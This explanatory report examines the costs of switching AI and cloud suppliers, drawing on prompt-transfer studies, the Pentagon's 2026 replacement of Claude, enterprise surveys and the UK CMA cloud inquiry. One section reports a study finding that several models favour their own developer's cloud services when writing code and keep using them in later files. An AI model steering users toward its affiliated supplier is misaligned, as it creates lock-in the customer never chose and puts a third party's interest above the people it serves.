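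A third version kept the 300-character limit but let each writer consult the complete record. On the games where the loss had been greatest, this recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models tested. Asking for a better-organised note made little difference. The games are artificial, so the percentages may not apply to office work, but Tarn should still keep its agents' logs as well as their summaries and have the new system write its own summary from the logs, because doing so costs little. *Handoff Debt* (2026) describes a similar problem in programming work. Handing over only the code seems efficient at first, but the successor then repeats tests and has to work out again what its predecessor intended.

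Written lessons from one model's experience can help other models. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), lessons built up on a mid-sized model raised Claude Opus 5's score by 15.6 points on a customer service test set in a simulated shop. They added only one point on a similar airline test, where Opus already scored close to 90. Three other models showed no measurable gain on the shop test.

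Moving notes or instructions to a new model doesn't transfer habits that nobody wrote down. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) gave other models the notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made while controlling a robot. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash more than doubled its success rate with them. But Astra always closed the gripper fully on an object it had lifted, so its notes never mentioned this, and models without that habit couldn't learn it from them. An office assistant can have similar habits. If Tarn's assistant always checks the currency before quoting a price, no one may think to put that in the instructions until a new model quotes euros as dollars.

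Future Shock, a website about AI, has tried to apply the idea to whole organisations. Its briefing *Owned AI* (Zinner, 2026) draws on eighty successor runs, which were internal drills in what survives when a model, supplier or employee leaves. Future Shock ran and reported the drills itself, and the company scenes in the briefing are invented, so it gives little idea of how much a typical firm would lose, but its account of the problem is still useful. Zinner describes a policy team that keeps all its finished documents but can no longer explain them, because the sources, rejected drafts and approvals were in a conversation with the old supplier's product. Zinner says the team had "leased" its capability. An organisation "owns" its capability if it keeps the links between its documents and that material itself, even if it rents every model.

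### Models that choose their own supplier's services

An AI model can also add to a customer's switching costs while it works. When Tarn asks an agent to write a program that sends delay notices, the agent may have to choose between messaging services from several cloud companies. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour services from companies they have ties to. The researchers gave thirteen models twenty kinds of task for which at least four cloud suppliers offer comparable services. Ten of the models had such ties, and three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, did not. Those three served as a baseline, since any model might choose Amazon's storage simply because it is popular.

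When writing single pieces of code, six of the ten models clearly favored their affiliated supplier. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than unaffiliated models did, and Amazon's Nova Pro chose Amazon's 12.2 points more often. The gaps widened to 39.2 and 30.8 points when the models worked as agents to build a ten-file project. Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably reduce the preference.

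The models tended to stick with the supplier they chose first. Each project included four later files for unrelated jobs, such as translation or storage, where any supplier would have worked. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had picked Google for the first file, it picked Google 90.3% of the time in those later files. Some of this could reflect a preference for using one supplier throughout, which programmers also have. But four of the five models that Catal and colleagues could compare stuck with their own supplier 30 to 47 percentage points more than outside models stuck with that supplier on the same task. The fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed almost no difference.

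The study does not show whether any company intended its model to favour its own services. A model trained on a company's own documentation might favour that company without anyone intending it. Catal and colleagues also did not measure the cost of replacing the chosen services, and they tested only Python code and no models from Anthropic. Still, a customer could end up depending on a supplier it never chose. If Tarn's program uses Google for messages, translation and storage, Tarn will have to rewrite three connections when it leaves, and it may learn about them only then. Tarn can reduce this risk by naming the services itself. When the researchers fixed the supplier used in the first file, the models largely used the same supplier in later files, and the effect was stronger when that supplier was the model's own developer.

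### What a company has to test for itself

Benchmarks leave out much of what a real move involves. Ganz and colleagues gave every model the same ready-to-use tools, but Tarn's new agent would need new credentials for each system, and SAP's rules might not allow it to connect the way the old one did. The experiments also leave out staff: even if a new model follows a copied prompt perfectly, 500 employees may keep phrasing their requests in the way that suited the old one.

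Rare cases are the third omission, and arithmetic shows why they are easy to miss. Suppose a new model gets one quote in 1,000 badly wrong. The chance that 500 randomly chosen test quotes include none of these errors is

0.999^500 ≈ 61%

so the test would probably look clean. Tarn would need about 3,000 random quotes for a 95% chance of seeing even one. It can do better by saving awkward cases as they arise, such as the customer with disputed invoices or the pallet that crosses two customs borders, and running all of them on every new model.

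A saved case consists of an input and either the right answer or a rule for judging one. Unlike a prompt, an adapter or an embedding, it contains nothing specific to a model, so it works with any supplier. Venkataraman and colleagues assume that the labelled examples stay the same while the model and the prompt change. Their two-day method depends on this because the software repeatedly proposes a prompt and scores it against the examples. A company without examples has to pay people to read the output and debate whether it is good enough.

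A company that scores too strictly could reject a good model over its wording. Amazon's scoring accepts synonyms, so a model that answers "navy blue" need not lose marks because the label is "navy". Without synonym matching, measured recall (the share of correct details found) fell by two to three points, more than most of the gains from adapting the text prompts. A company could make a similar mistake by using the old model's answers as the answer key, because it would then measure how closely the new model imitates the old one.

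Suppose Tarn spends $15,000 on a set of test cases and keeps it outside its supplier's product. If Tarn moves, the set saves 150 engineering hours, worth $15,000, and halves the one-in-ten chance of a botched changeover, worth another $10,000. Tarn's switching cost drops from $180,000 to $155,000, and the premium its supplier can charge before Tarn would gain by leaving drops from $10 to about $8.60 per seat per month. If the supplier had been charging the full premium, Tarn could recover more than the cost of the test set in its next three-year contract without moving, as long as the supplier believed Tarn could move.

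## The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense removed Claude and Anthropic's other products, and had to replace them throughout the organisation by a fixed date. The case shows how a large organisation copes with such a change, which benchmarks can't. Most companies keep these moves private, but much about this one is known from court filings, leaked memos and officials' remarks.

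The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held these measures unlawful (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). But in September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a parallel case, according to DefenseScoop (Vincent, 2026).

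### The only model on the classified networks

In February 2026, Claude was the only AI model in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). It ran there through a partnership with Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available only on unclassified systems. Three days before the ban, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which was not yet true of the classified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, had warned Hegseth about this dependence on one supplier. Fortune (2026) quoted him calling it "a whoa moment for the whole leadership".

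The Pentagon mainly used Claude to sift through and summarise intelligence reports. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, describes it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent, with no connection to anything that could launch a weapon. That made it easier to remove than an agent that places orders or changes records. But developers had also written software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and built their own agents to search large amounts of data.

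After delivering a model, Anthropic could not see how the military used it, alter it or shut it down, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. This gave the Pentagon an advantage over customers of OpenAI's Assistants API. It could keep Claude running while it prepared a successor, and it did so during the war with Iran.

### Seven months and three deadlines

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude within hours. The government's personnel office blocked access on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. An investor in defence start-ups said ten of the firms it backs had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Replacing Claude takes longer than ceasing to use it. The health department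 announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

Hegseth gave the military longer, six months, which would have ended on 27 August. A memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then gave commanders 180 days. The court dates this memo 5 March, but CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* and later reports date it 6 March, which makes the deadline 2 September. The memo also covered contractors' work for the Pentagon. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical missions with no workable alternative. On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's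 *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

On 26 March the San Francisco court suspended the February and March orders but left the Pentagon free to change supplier. On 2 April Davies issued a second memo, which Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes as almost identical to the first. It omitted the first memo's description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk" and started a new 180-day period that ended on 29 September. The timing suggests that the Pentagon restarted the period for legal rather than technical reasons, though it did not explain the change.

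The order then moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own version, which was less than a page long. On 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. In early June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

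On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 90% could refer to systems, users or the amount of work. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

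The same article puts the delay at about two months from a planned finish at the end of August. The dates do not support that figure:

| Basis of the deadline | Deadline | Days from the deadline to 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Six months from Hegseth's announcement | 27 August | 39 |
| 180 days from the first memo | 2 September | 33 |
| 180 days from the second memo | 29 September | 6 |

The Pentagon stopped using Claude at most 39 days after the original deadline and at most six days after the final one. These figures count to 5 October, the date of the BBC's report. Use may have ended a few days earlier, so the Pentagon could have met the final deadline. Changes to the deadline account for 33 of the 39 days, so the delay is weak evidence of how hard the technical work was.

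The removal may also have had exceptions. Davies could have granted exemptions, and the court's order cites April news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model.

### Replacing the model and rebuilding Maven

Installing a different model was the easy part of replacing Claude. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". The Pentagon also had practice replacing models, because it could not update Claude in place and had to replace the old version completely each time. Before each replacement, the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested the new version with prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. The Pentagon would have repeated those tests for the next version of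 Claude anyway, so not all of the testing counts as a switching cost.

The software around the model needed more work. The largest known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that analyses intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. Maven relied on prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026). One source told Reuters that Palantir would have to change the model and rebuild parts of its software.

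In the prompt experiments, prompts copied to a new model usually scored only a few points lower. A few points matter more in targeting than in a shopping catalogue, so Palantir probably had to spend more time testing prompts than rewriting them. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Stanley had expected the transition to start no earlier than mid-April, so Maven probably moved between then and July. Because Palantir runs the platform centrally, it could make many of the changes just once and have them apply to every command that uses it.

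Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. Software firms build on one another's products, so a contractor might use a planning tool for years without knowing that it sends text to Claude. Breaking Defense wrote that even compiling an accurate inventory could be complex. Trade associations told the court that their members also had no clear guidance on "Anthropic-assisted work product" already embedded in what they sold. A program that Claude wrote still runs without Claude, so a company that changed supplier voluntarily would keep it, but these contractors had to ask whether they were allowed to.

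### Certification estimates and what happened

Any software on a classified network needs security approval. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in March that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. That estimate was plausible, since Anthropic had needed 18 months of vetting to get its top-secret clearance. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

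The removal took just over seven months. Saunders's estimate would have put the end between March and September 2027. The estimates probably differ from what happened because Saunders was describing the replacement of a whole system, whereas Maven stayed in place and only the model inside it changed. The replacement suppliers were also already working with the Pentagon on unclassified systems, and the order came from the president, so officials had reason to prioritize these approvals. It is unclear whether every replacement went through full certification. If some received only temporary approval, part of the work remains.

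A forecast from late February was closer. In Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026), sources said the military could be without a comparable tool on its classified networks for three months or longer. Claude remained in use during the changeover, so there was no such gap across the military, but Maven seems to have taken about three months or a little more to move. The senior official's prediction to Axios that a replacement would be massively disruptive was harder to judge. The Pentagon kept fighting a war during the move, but several of its staff described losing time and tools.

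### Learning a new model's mistakes

Claude's users had learned by trial and error which prompts worked badly and which answers needed a second look. A new model makes different mistakes. If, for example, Claude often got dates wrong in its summaries and its replacement sometimes confuses people with similar names, an analyst who has learned to check the dates could approve a summary about the wrong person. Kahn worries that people will trust the new model too much at first. According to Scientific American, the most exposed are power users, who had customised their workflows most and knew Claude's weaknesses best.

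Opinions of the replacements changed over the year. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic, so he had reason to praise the replacements. Users were also comparing new models with the Claude they had before the ban. By September they would have had newer versions of Claude if the Pentagon had stayed with Anthropic.

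Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. This is one person's estimate, and the official mostly blamed the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, GenAI.mil, rather than the models on it. The portal offered this official no API access, no way to build agents and no connection to email. Claude was never on GenAI.mil, so the removal did not cause this gap. The official's account suggests that connections to other software can affect productivity more than the choice of model.

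### Spreadsheets and deliberate delay

Before the replacements were ready, staff did some of Claude's former work by hand in Microsoft Excel, such as querying large sets of data, an official told Air Force Times. Developers complained that they would lose the agents they had built. Another senior official sympathised but said developers should not rely on a single tool.

A Pentagon technologist said other staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows, which would have added to the work of leaving. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Most people eventually complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this".

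Waiting may have been reasonable. Imagine that Tarn Freight's owners order it to drop its AI supplier within six months, and its managers see a 50% chance that the owners will change their minds. Starting immediately would cost Tarn the full $180,000, while waiting three months would give it a 50% chance of spending nothing. Waiting is cheaper on average unless the late start more than doubles the cost, to over $360,000. Tarn might still decide that the risk of botching a hurried changeover is too great.

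Officials and contractors also had to choose between moving quickly to a new supplier and leaving Claude in a way that allowed a quick return. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs from costs that recur with each switch. Users who already know Claude could return to it without much new training, and saved prompts would still be there, but security approvals might have to start again.

### Several models on one platform

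The Pentagon replaced Claude with several suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the ban. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the unclassified GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model from any company, because the best model might change every month.

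Using several models, a form of multi-homing, also strengthens the Pentagon's bargaining position, because each supplier knows the others' models are already installed. An official admitted to Axios in February that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three companies. Arguments about terms continued, however. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted lawful use, then added surveillance limits after a backlash from its staff and the public, according to Scientific American.

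As the Pentagon spread its work over more models, it moved more of that work onto Maven. In a memo reported on 21 March, two weeks after the first removal memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set out plans to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable funding. Every regional command already used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). By September, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems, an official told Croxton in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Marine Corps has ordered its units to use a new app for situation reports that will be part of Maven, according to DefenseScoop.

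Staff are learning the platform as well. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, based on a report of more than 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The Army is developing a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (U.S. Army).

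A rough calculation shows how the two kinds of dependence differ. Take the $50 an hour used for Tarn's staff, and suppose that a new model inside Maven requires two hours of retraining while a new platform requires a course as long as the Army's:

80,000 × 2 × $50 = $8 million

80,000 × 8 × $50 = $32 million

The second figure excludes what would probably be the larger costs of leaving Maven: moving the data, rebuilding the apps inside it, and replacing whatever took over from the six to ten older systems. Many of those older systems may no longer be available.

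Maven thus makes it easier for the Pentagon to change models but harder to change platforms. That may be a good trade, since models change much faster than platforms. Nothing suggests that the Pentagon wants to leave Palantir, so it is not yet locked in. But if Palantir raised its prices or, like Anthropic, objected to some use of its product, the Pentagon would have no rival platform ready, whereas in February it had three rival models.

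### What an ordinary company can learn from it

A company like Tarn would face most of the same switching costs. It could change the model quickly, but it would have to test its workflows, find uses of the old model hidden inside other suppliers' products, and teach staff to look for new kinds of mistakes. An up-to-date list of those uses would save it from compiling one under a deadline, as the Air Force's contractors had to.

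Tarn might have less control over the timing than the Pentagon did. Companies usually call a model on the supplier's own servers, so the supplier can end access, whereas Anthropic couldn't switch off the models it had delivered to the Pentagon. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already offered to help with the handover. Tarn cannot threaten prosecution and might be leaving on bad terms, so it would need a contract that guarantees a transition period.

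Tarn would not need approval for classified networks. Banks and hospitals have their own security and compliance reviews, which can also take months, but a haulage firm could probably start using a new assistant as soon as its IT staff approved it.

The political order to remove Claude limits the comparison more, because the Pentagon's staff had to switch, whereas Tarn could stay if switching cost more than it was worth. The Pentagon's success shows that an organisation can replace a deeply embedded model in about seven months, but not that doing so was worth the money or that customers with the same switching costs would leave voluntarily. Many of the people using Claude wanted to keep it, and some of them called the change wasteful.

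A bad changeover also could not put the Pentagon out of business. It could assign staff and public money to the move without having to show a return, and its suppliers had strong reasons to help because whichever one won the work would replace Anthropic. A company with one engineer to spare might take longer to move a far smaller system.

No full cost of the removal appears to be public. Saunders called it "substantial" without giving a figure. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, and Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the government could be worth more than $1 billion, but these figures don't measure the cost of replacing Claude. Aproper total would include Palantir's rebuilding, the security reviews, the contractors' searches, the retraining, and the hours that analysts spent in Excel on work Claude used to do. The Pentagon may never have counted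 those hours.

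## How often business customers change AI and cloud suppliers

The Pentagon stopped using Claude because the president ordered it to. For companies that are free to choose, the figures seem to conflict. Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%, according to *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). Yet when Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed teams that build AI applications, only 11% had changed supplier in the past year. Another 66% had upgraded their model without changing supplier, and 23% had changed nothing.

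Both sets of figures can be right, because a supplier can lose share without losing a customer. Suppose a firm spends $100 a month with supplier A, then starts a second project and spends another $100 a month with supplier B. A's share of the firm's spending falls from 100% to 50%, although A still receives its $100. A's market share also falls if most first-time buyers choose B.

OpenAI's sales grew while its market share shrank. Tully and colleagues estimate that spending on model APIs was $12.5 billion in 2025, so OpenAI's 27% share was about $3.4 billion. They estimate that businesses spent $1.7 billion on generative AI of every kind in 2023, so OpenAI's half of the model market was at most $0.85 billion. By these estimates, its sales grew at least roughly fourfold.

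According to Menlo's 2024 report, quoted by Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, Anthropic doubled its share partly because "some enterprises switched from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet". Market shares alone can't show how much of the change came from customers switching.

### How far to trust the 11%

Both 2025 reports come from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which discloses in both that it has invested in Anthropic. A low switching rate suits an investor in any AI supplier because it suggests that customers will stay. The reports' market shares are estimates based on how much of their work respondents said each model did. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company's use and checked the results against published accounts.

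The 11 per cent switching figure comes from Menlo's survey of 150 technical leaders in June and July 2025. They worked at companies with at least 5,000 employees or at startups that had raised at least $5 million. Eleven per cent of 150 is about 16 people, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The respondents were also building their own AI applications, so the survey would not have included a company like Tarn Freight, which bought a finished platform.

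The published answers also add up to 100%, which leaves no separate category for teams that kept their old supplier and added another. The 11% is a share of teams, whereas the market shares give more weight to heavy users. If one large maker of programming tools moved to Anthropic, it could noticeably change the market shares but would barely affect the 11%.

Customers upgraded models much faster than they changed suppliers. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude 4 Sonnet, and the share using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83% to 16%, according to Menlo Ventures. Those teams had to test a new model, as they would have with a rival's, so testing is unlikely to be the main reason teams stay with a supplier. However, a successor from the same company probably requires fewer changes than a rival's model would.

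Tully and colleagues estimate that startups' share of revenue from AI applications rose from 36% to 63% in a year. The programming tool Cursor took customers from GitHub Copilot, an earlier product backed by Microsoft, partly by letting programmers use new models from any developer as soon as they came out. Established firms kept 56% of the market for AI infrastructure, where customers often stay with the data platforms they already trust. This difference is roughly what one would expect if switching costs depend on how much data and how many connections a customer has built up. However, most of this spending was new, so it reflects customers' first choice of supplier more than switching.

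### Adding suppliers instead of replacing them

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed executives at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies in January 2026. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that 81% of the companies used or were testing models from at least three families, up from 68% in mid-2025. In a separate 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers, 37% had at least five models in regular use, up from 29% the year before.

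The investor in OpenAI found that 78% of companies regularly used OpenAI's models and 44% used Anthropic's, whereas the investor in Anthropic found Anthropic ahead. The two investors measured different things, so OpenAI could have more customers while Anthropic's customers each spend more. An independent panel of about 1,000 companies also found OpenAI more widely used, at about 85% of companies against 55% for Anthropic.

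*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* argues that large companies use several suppliers because each is better at different tasks. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, at first used only OpenAI's models. Its own tests then showed that Google's Gemini was strongest at drafting and OpenAI's o3 at pre-trial analysis, so it now sends work to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Harvey would count among the 81% but not among the customers that switched.

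### What customers do when changing models is easy

Usage records avoid some of the problems with surveys. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) analysed usage data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one API. Two of the four economists work at Microsoft and one works partly at Amazon, and both companies sell AI services.

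Developers on OpenRouter can change suppliers without writing a new integration, so the technical cost of switching is low. The ranking of suppliers there changed quickly. Anthropic had half of all usage at its peak in early 2025, Google overtook it with just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share from both after releasing a cheap programming model in August. The ten most popular models in December 2025, none of which existed in February, accounted for about 60% of usage.

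Demirer and colleagues then compared usage of several new models with usage of the five most popular models at the time, over the 20 days before and after each release. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Claude 4 Sonnet likewise replaced mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was released, usage of other models fell little, and total usage grew roughly in step with usage of the new model.

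This matches Menlo's finding that most teams upgrade with their existing supplier, and it happened where switching took little programming. The economists conclude that Claude's users wanted something particular to Claude. Prompts tailored to Claude could also have kept some of them, since OpenRouter makes it easier to reach another model but doesn't rewrite the prompts. Twenty days is too short to detect a slow move to a rival. The records mostly cover total usage, so they don't show what share of customers left a supplier in a year.

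Lower prices attracted fewer customers than one might expect. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet their share of usage rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks miss some differences in quality, or that customers worry about privacy and support.

The economists also estimated how customers respond to price when quality is the same. Several companies often host the same open model, so they compared daily usage as those hosts' prices changed. A host that cut its price by 1% handled about 1.1% more text. If customers cared only about price and could move freely, a small cut should have won nearly all the business. Since changing host on OpenRouter is easy, the modest response probably reflects differences in speed, reliability or data policies, or customers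 who weren't paying attention. A weak response to price therefore need not mean lock-in. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some requests, partly by price. The estimate doesn't show how many OpenAI customers would leave for a cheaper Anthropic model.

The records show no clear sign that suppliers raise prices once customers depend on them. Most closed models kept their launch price, and new versions usually cost about the same as the ones they replaced. But the lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell to roughly a thousandth of its starting level in two years, so a supplier that keeps an old model's price steady can end up charging its remaining users far more than the market rate. The data exclude discounts that large customers negotiate privately.

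### One main model for most firms

Demirer and colleagues used the Azure data, which follow individual firms, to measure how many models each firm used. The share of firms using only one model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to slightly over 50% in mid-2025. Most firms that used multiple models still did more than 90% of their work with one, which the economists interpret as a sign that they were experimenting with the others.

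These figures count models rather than suppliers, and OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time. A firm that sent hard questions to one OpenAI model and easy ones to a cheaper OpenAI model would count as using two models, though it would still depend entirely on OpenAI. A firm that used OpenAI through Azure and Claude through Amazon would count as using one model. A later version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis uses only OpenRouter data.

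The earlier paper *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Azure result, because an app may offer its users a choice of models, while a firm on Azure may need a model for a single task.

A trial account still makes it somewhat easier to leave a supplier. If Tarn does 95% of its work with one supplier and 5% with another, it has already arranged the second supplier's contract and security review. But it would still have to move its indexes and agents and change its staff's habits, which account for most of its $180,000 switching cost. The 81% in Andreessen Horowitz's survey therefore overstates how many companies could move their main work quickly.

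### Cloud customers almost never switch

Cloud suppliers rent out computing power, storage and the tools for running software on them. The cloud market is older than the one for language models, and its customers switch far less often. Fewer than 1% change supplier each year, according to *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the final decision of an inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). If 1% switched each year and every customer were equally likely to do so, about 5% would have switched at least once after five years. At Menlo's 11%, about 44% would have. The comparison is rough because the CMA looked at cloud customers of all sizes and Menlo looked at a small group of AI developers.

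Using several clouds is more common than switching, but still unusual among small and medium-sized customers. Large customers do it more often, though they too spend most of their cloud budget with one supplier. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30 to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in 2024, and Google, the third largest, had 5 to 10%.

The CMA blamed both fees and technology. Suppliers charge egress fees when customers move data out, and these fees most affect small customers and those with a lot of stored data. Each cloud also has its own features and interfaces, so programs written for one may need changes to run on another, and staff trained on one have to learn the other. The delay in sending data between clouds also discourages companies from splitting a program across two of them.

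The CMA cleared some practices that look like lock-in. It found that discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount did not harm competition in their current form, because rivals could profitably match them. It also found that the free credits suppliers give new customers did not harm competition, though it thought they might if the credits grew.

The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charges AWS and Google more for its software than it charges its own cloud customers. A company that runs Microsoft's database software on Azure may therefore pay more if it moves to AWS. This discourages leaving as effectively as a switching cost, though it isn't strictly one because the customer pays it as part of the new supplier's price.

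AI had so far made little difference to which cloud customers chose, though the CMA expected its influence to grow.

### Satisfied customers and trapped customers

A switching rate below 1% does not prove lock-in. Suppose two cloud suppliers each have 1,000 customers and lose ten in a year, a switching rate of 1%. At one, the remaining 990 all think they have the best supplier. At the other, 400 of the remaining 990 would rather use a rival but can't justify the cost of moving.

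The CMA concluded that barriers to switching "lock customers into their initial choice of provider". Besides the switching rate, it had evidence of specific barriers, and it found that Microsoft and AWS had earned well above their cost of capital for years. But customers also told it that the suppliers offered quality and innovation, and some prices had fallen. The CMA did not estimate how many customers would have left if switching had been free. Its figure of £500 million a year in extra costs is hypothetical and shows what would follow if prices were 5% too high.

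Comparing new customers with existing ones would help identify switching costs. If 40% of first-time buyers chose a particular rival this year and almost none of the market leader's customers moved to it, switching costs would be a likely reason. The comparison could still exaggerate lock-in, because existing customers may have chosen the leader for needs that new buyers don't share. Researchers could deal with this by following the same companies as prices and quality change, as the orange juice study did with households.

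Cases where leaving suddenly became easier provide better evidence. When American businesses became able to keep their toll-free numbers after changing carriers, phone companies cut their prices. In AI, when OpenAI closed its Assistants API, every customer using it had to do some rebuilding even to stay with OpenAI, so leaving took less extra work than before. OpenAI's records could show whether more customers left then than in an ordinary year. Records of companies that got a quote from a rival, priced the move and then gave up would also help, because switching rates don't show these attempts.

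### Cheaper exits from the cloud

Britain may soon have evidence of this kind. In March 2026 Microsoft and AWS agreed to make leaving cheaper, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). UK customers now have 180 days to move their data without egress fees when they switch, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at AWS, and can qualify by moving a single service. Both companies also agreed to charge no more than cost for data transfers between clouds that a customer uses at the same time. Some of these changes extend what the European Union's Data Act already required.

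Microsoft and AWS will give the CMA data on how many customers use the new terms. If switching rises, the fees were probably holding some customers back. If it doesn't, customers may be satisfied, or technical barriers may matter more than the fees. For Tarn, the fee would be a minor part of the cost of switching. If it stored 50,000 gigabytes in the cloud and paid 8 cents for each gigabyte it took out, the fee would be $4,000, or 40 hours of an engineer's time at the rate used earlier. Rewriting its programs for another cloud would take far longer.

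The CMA's inquiry had recommended that its board investigate AWS's and Microsoft's cloud businesses under new digital markets powers, which let the CMA give a company "strategic market status" and then write rules for it. The board chose to keep negotiating with both companies over cloud services, with a review after six months. However, it saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing and decided to investigate Microsoft's business software instead.

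### Microsoft's business software and Copilot

The investigation covers Windows, the Office applications, and related database and security products. The CMA opened it partly because suppliers were building AI into programs that office staff use every day. Some rivals had complained of limits on how their products could connect to Microsoft's. If Tarn's staff write in Word and the AI assistant it prefers can't work properly there, Tarn may choose Microsoft's Copilot instead. Slack's rules could affect Tarn's choice of search tool in the same way.

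Bundling can put a rival at a disadvantage even when its product connects perfectly with the customer's other software. Suppose, using invented prices, that Office costs $30 a seat, Copilot costs $20 on its own, and the two together cost $40. A company that already needs Office can add Copilot for $10. An equally good rival assistant that costs $15 is cheaper than Copilot alone but more expensive than adding Copilot through the bundle. The bundle saves $10 a seat for customers who want both products, but over time it could leave them with fewer alternatives.

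On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. More than one million British businesses and public bodies use the products concerned (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). The CMA thinks Microsoft makes switching too difficult (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). Possible measures include rules on bundling and easier connections for outside developers (Telecompaper, *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft*).

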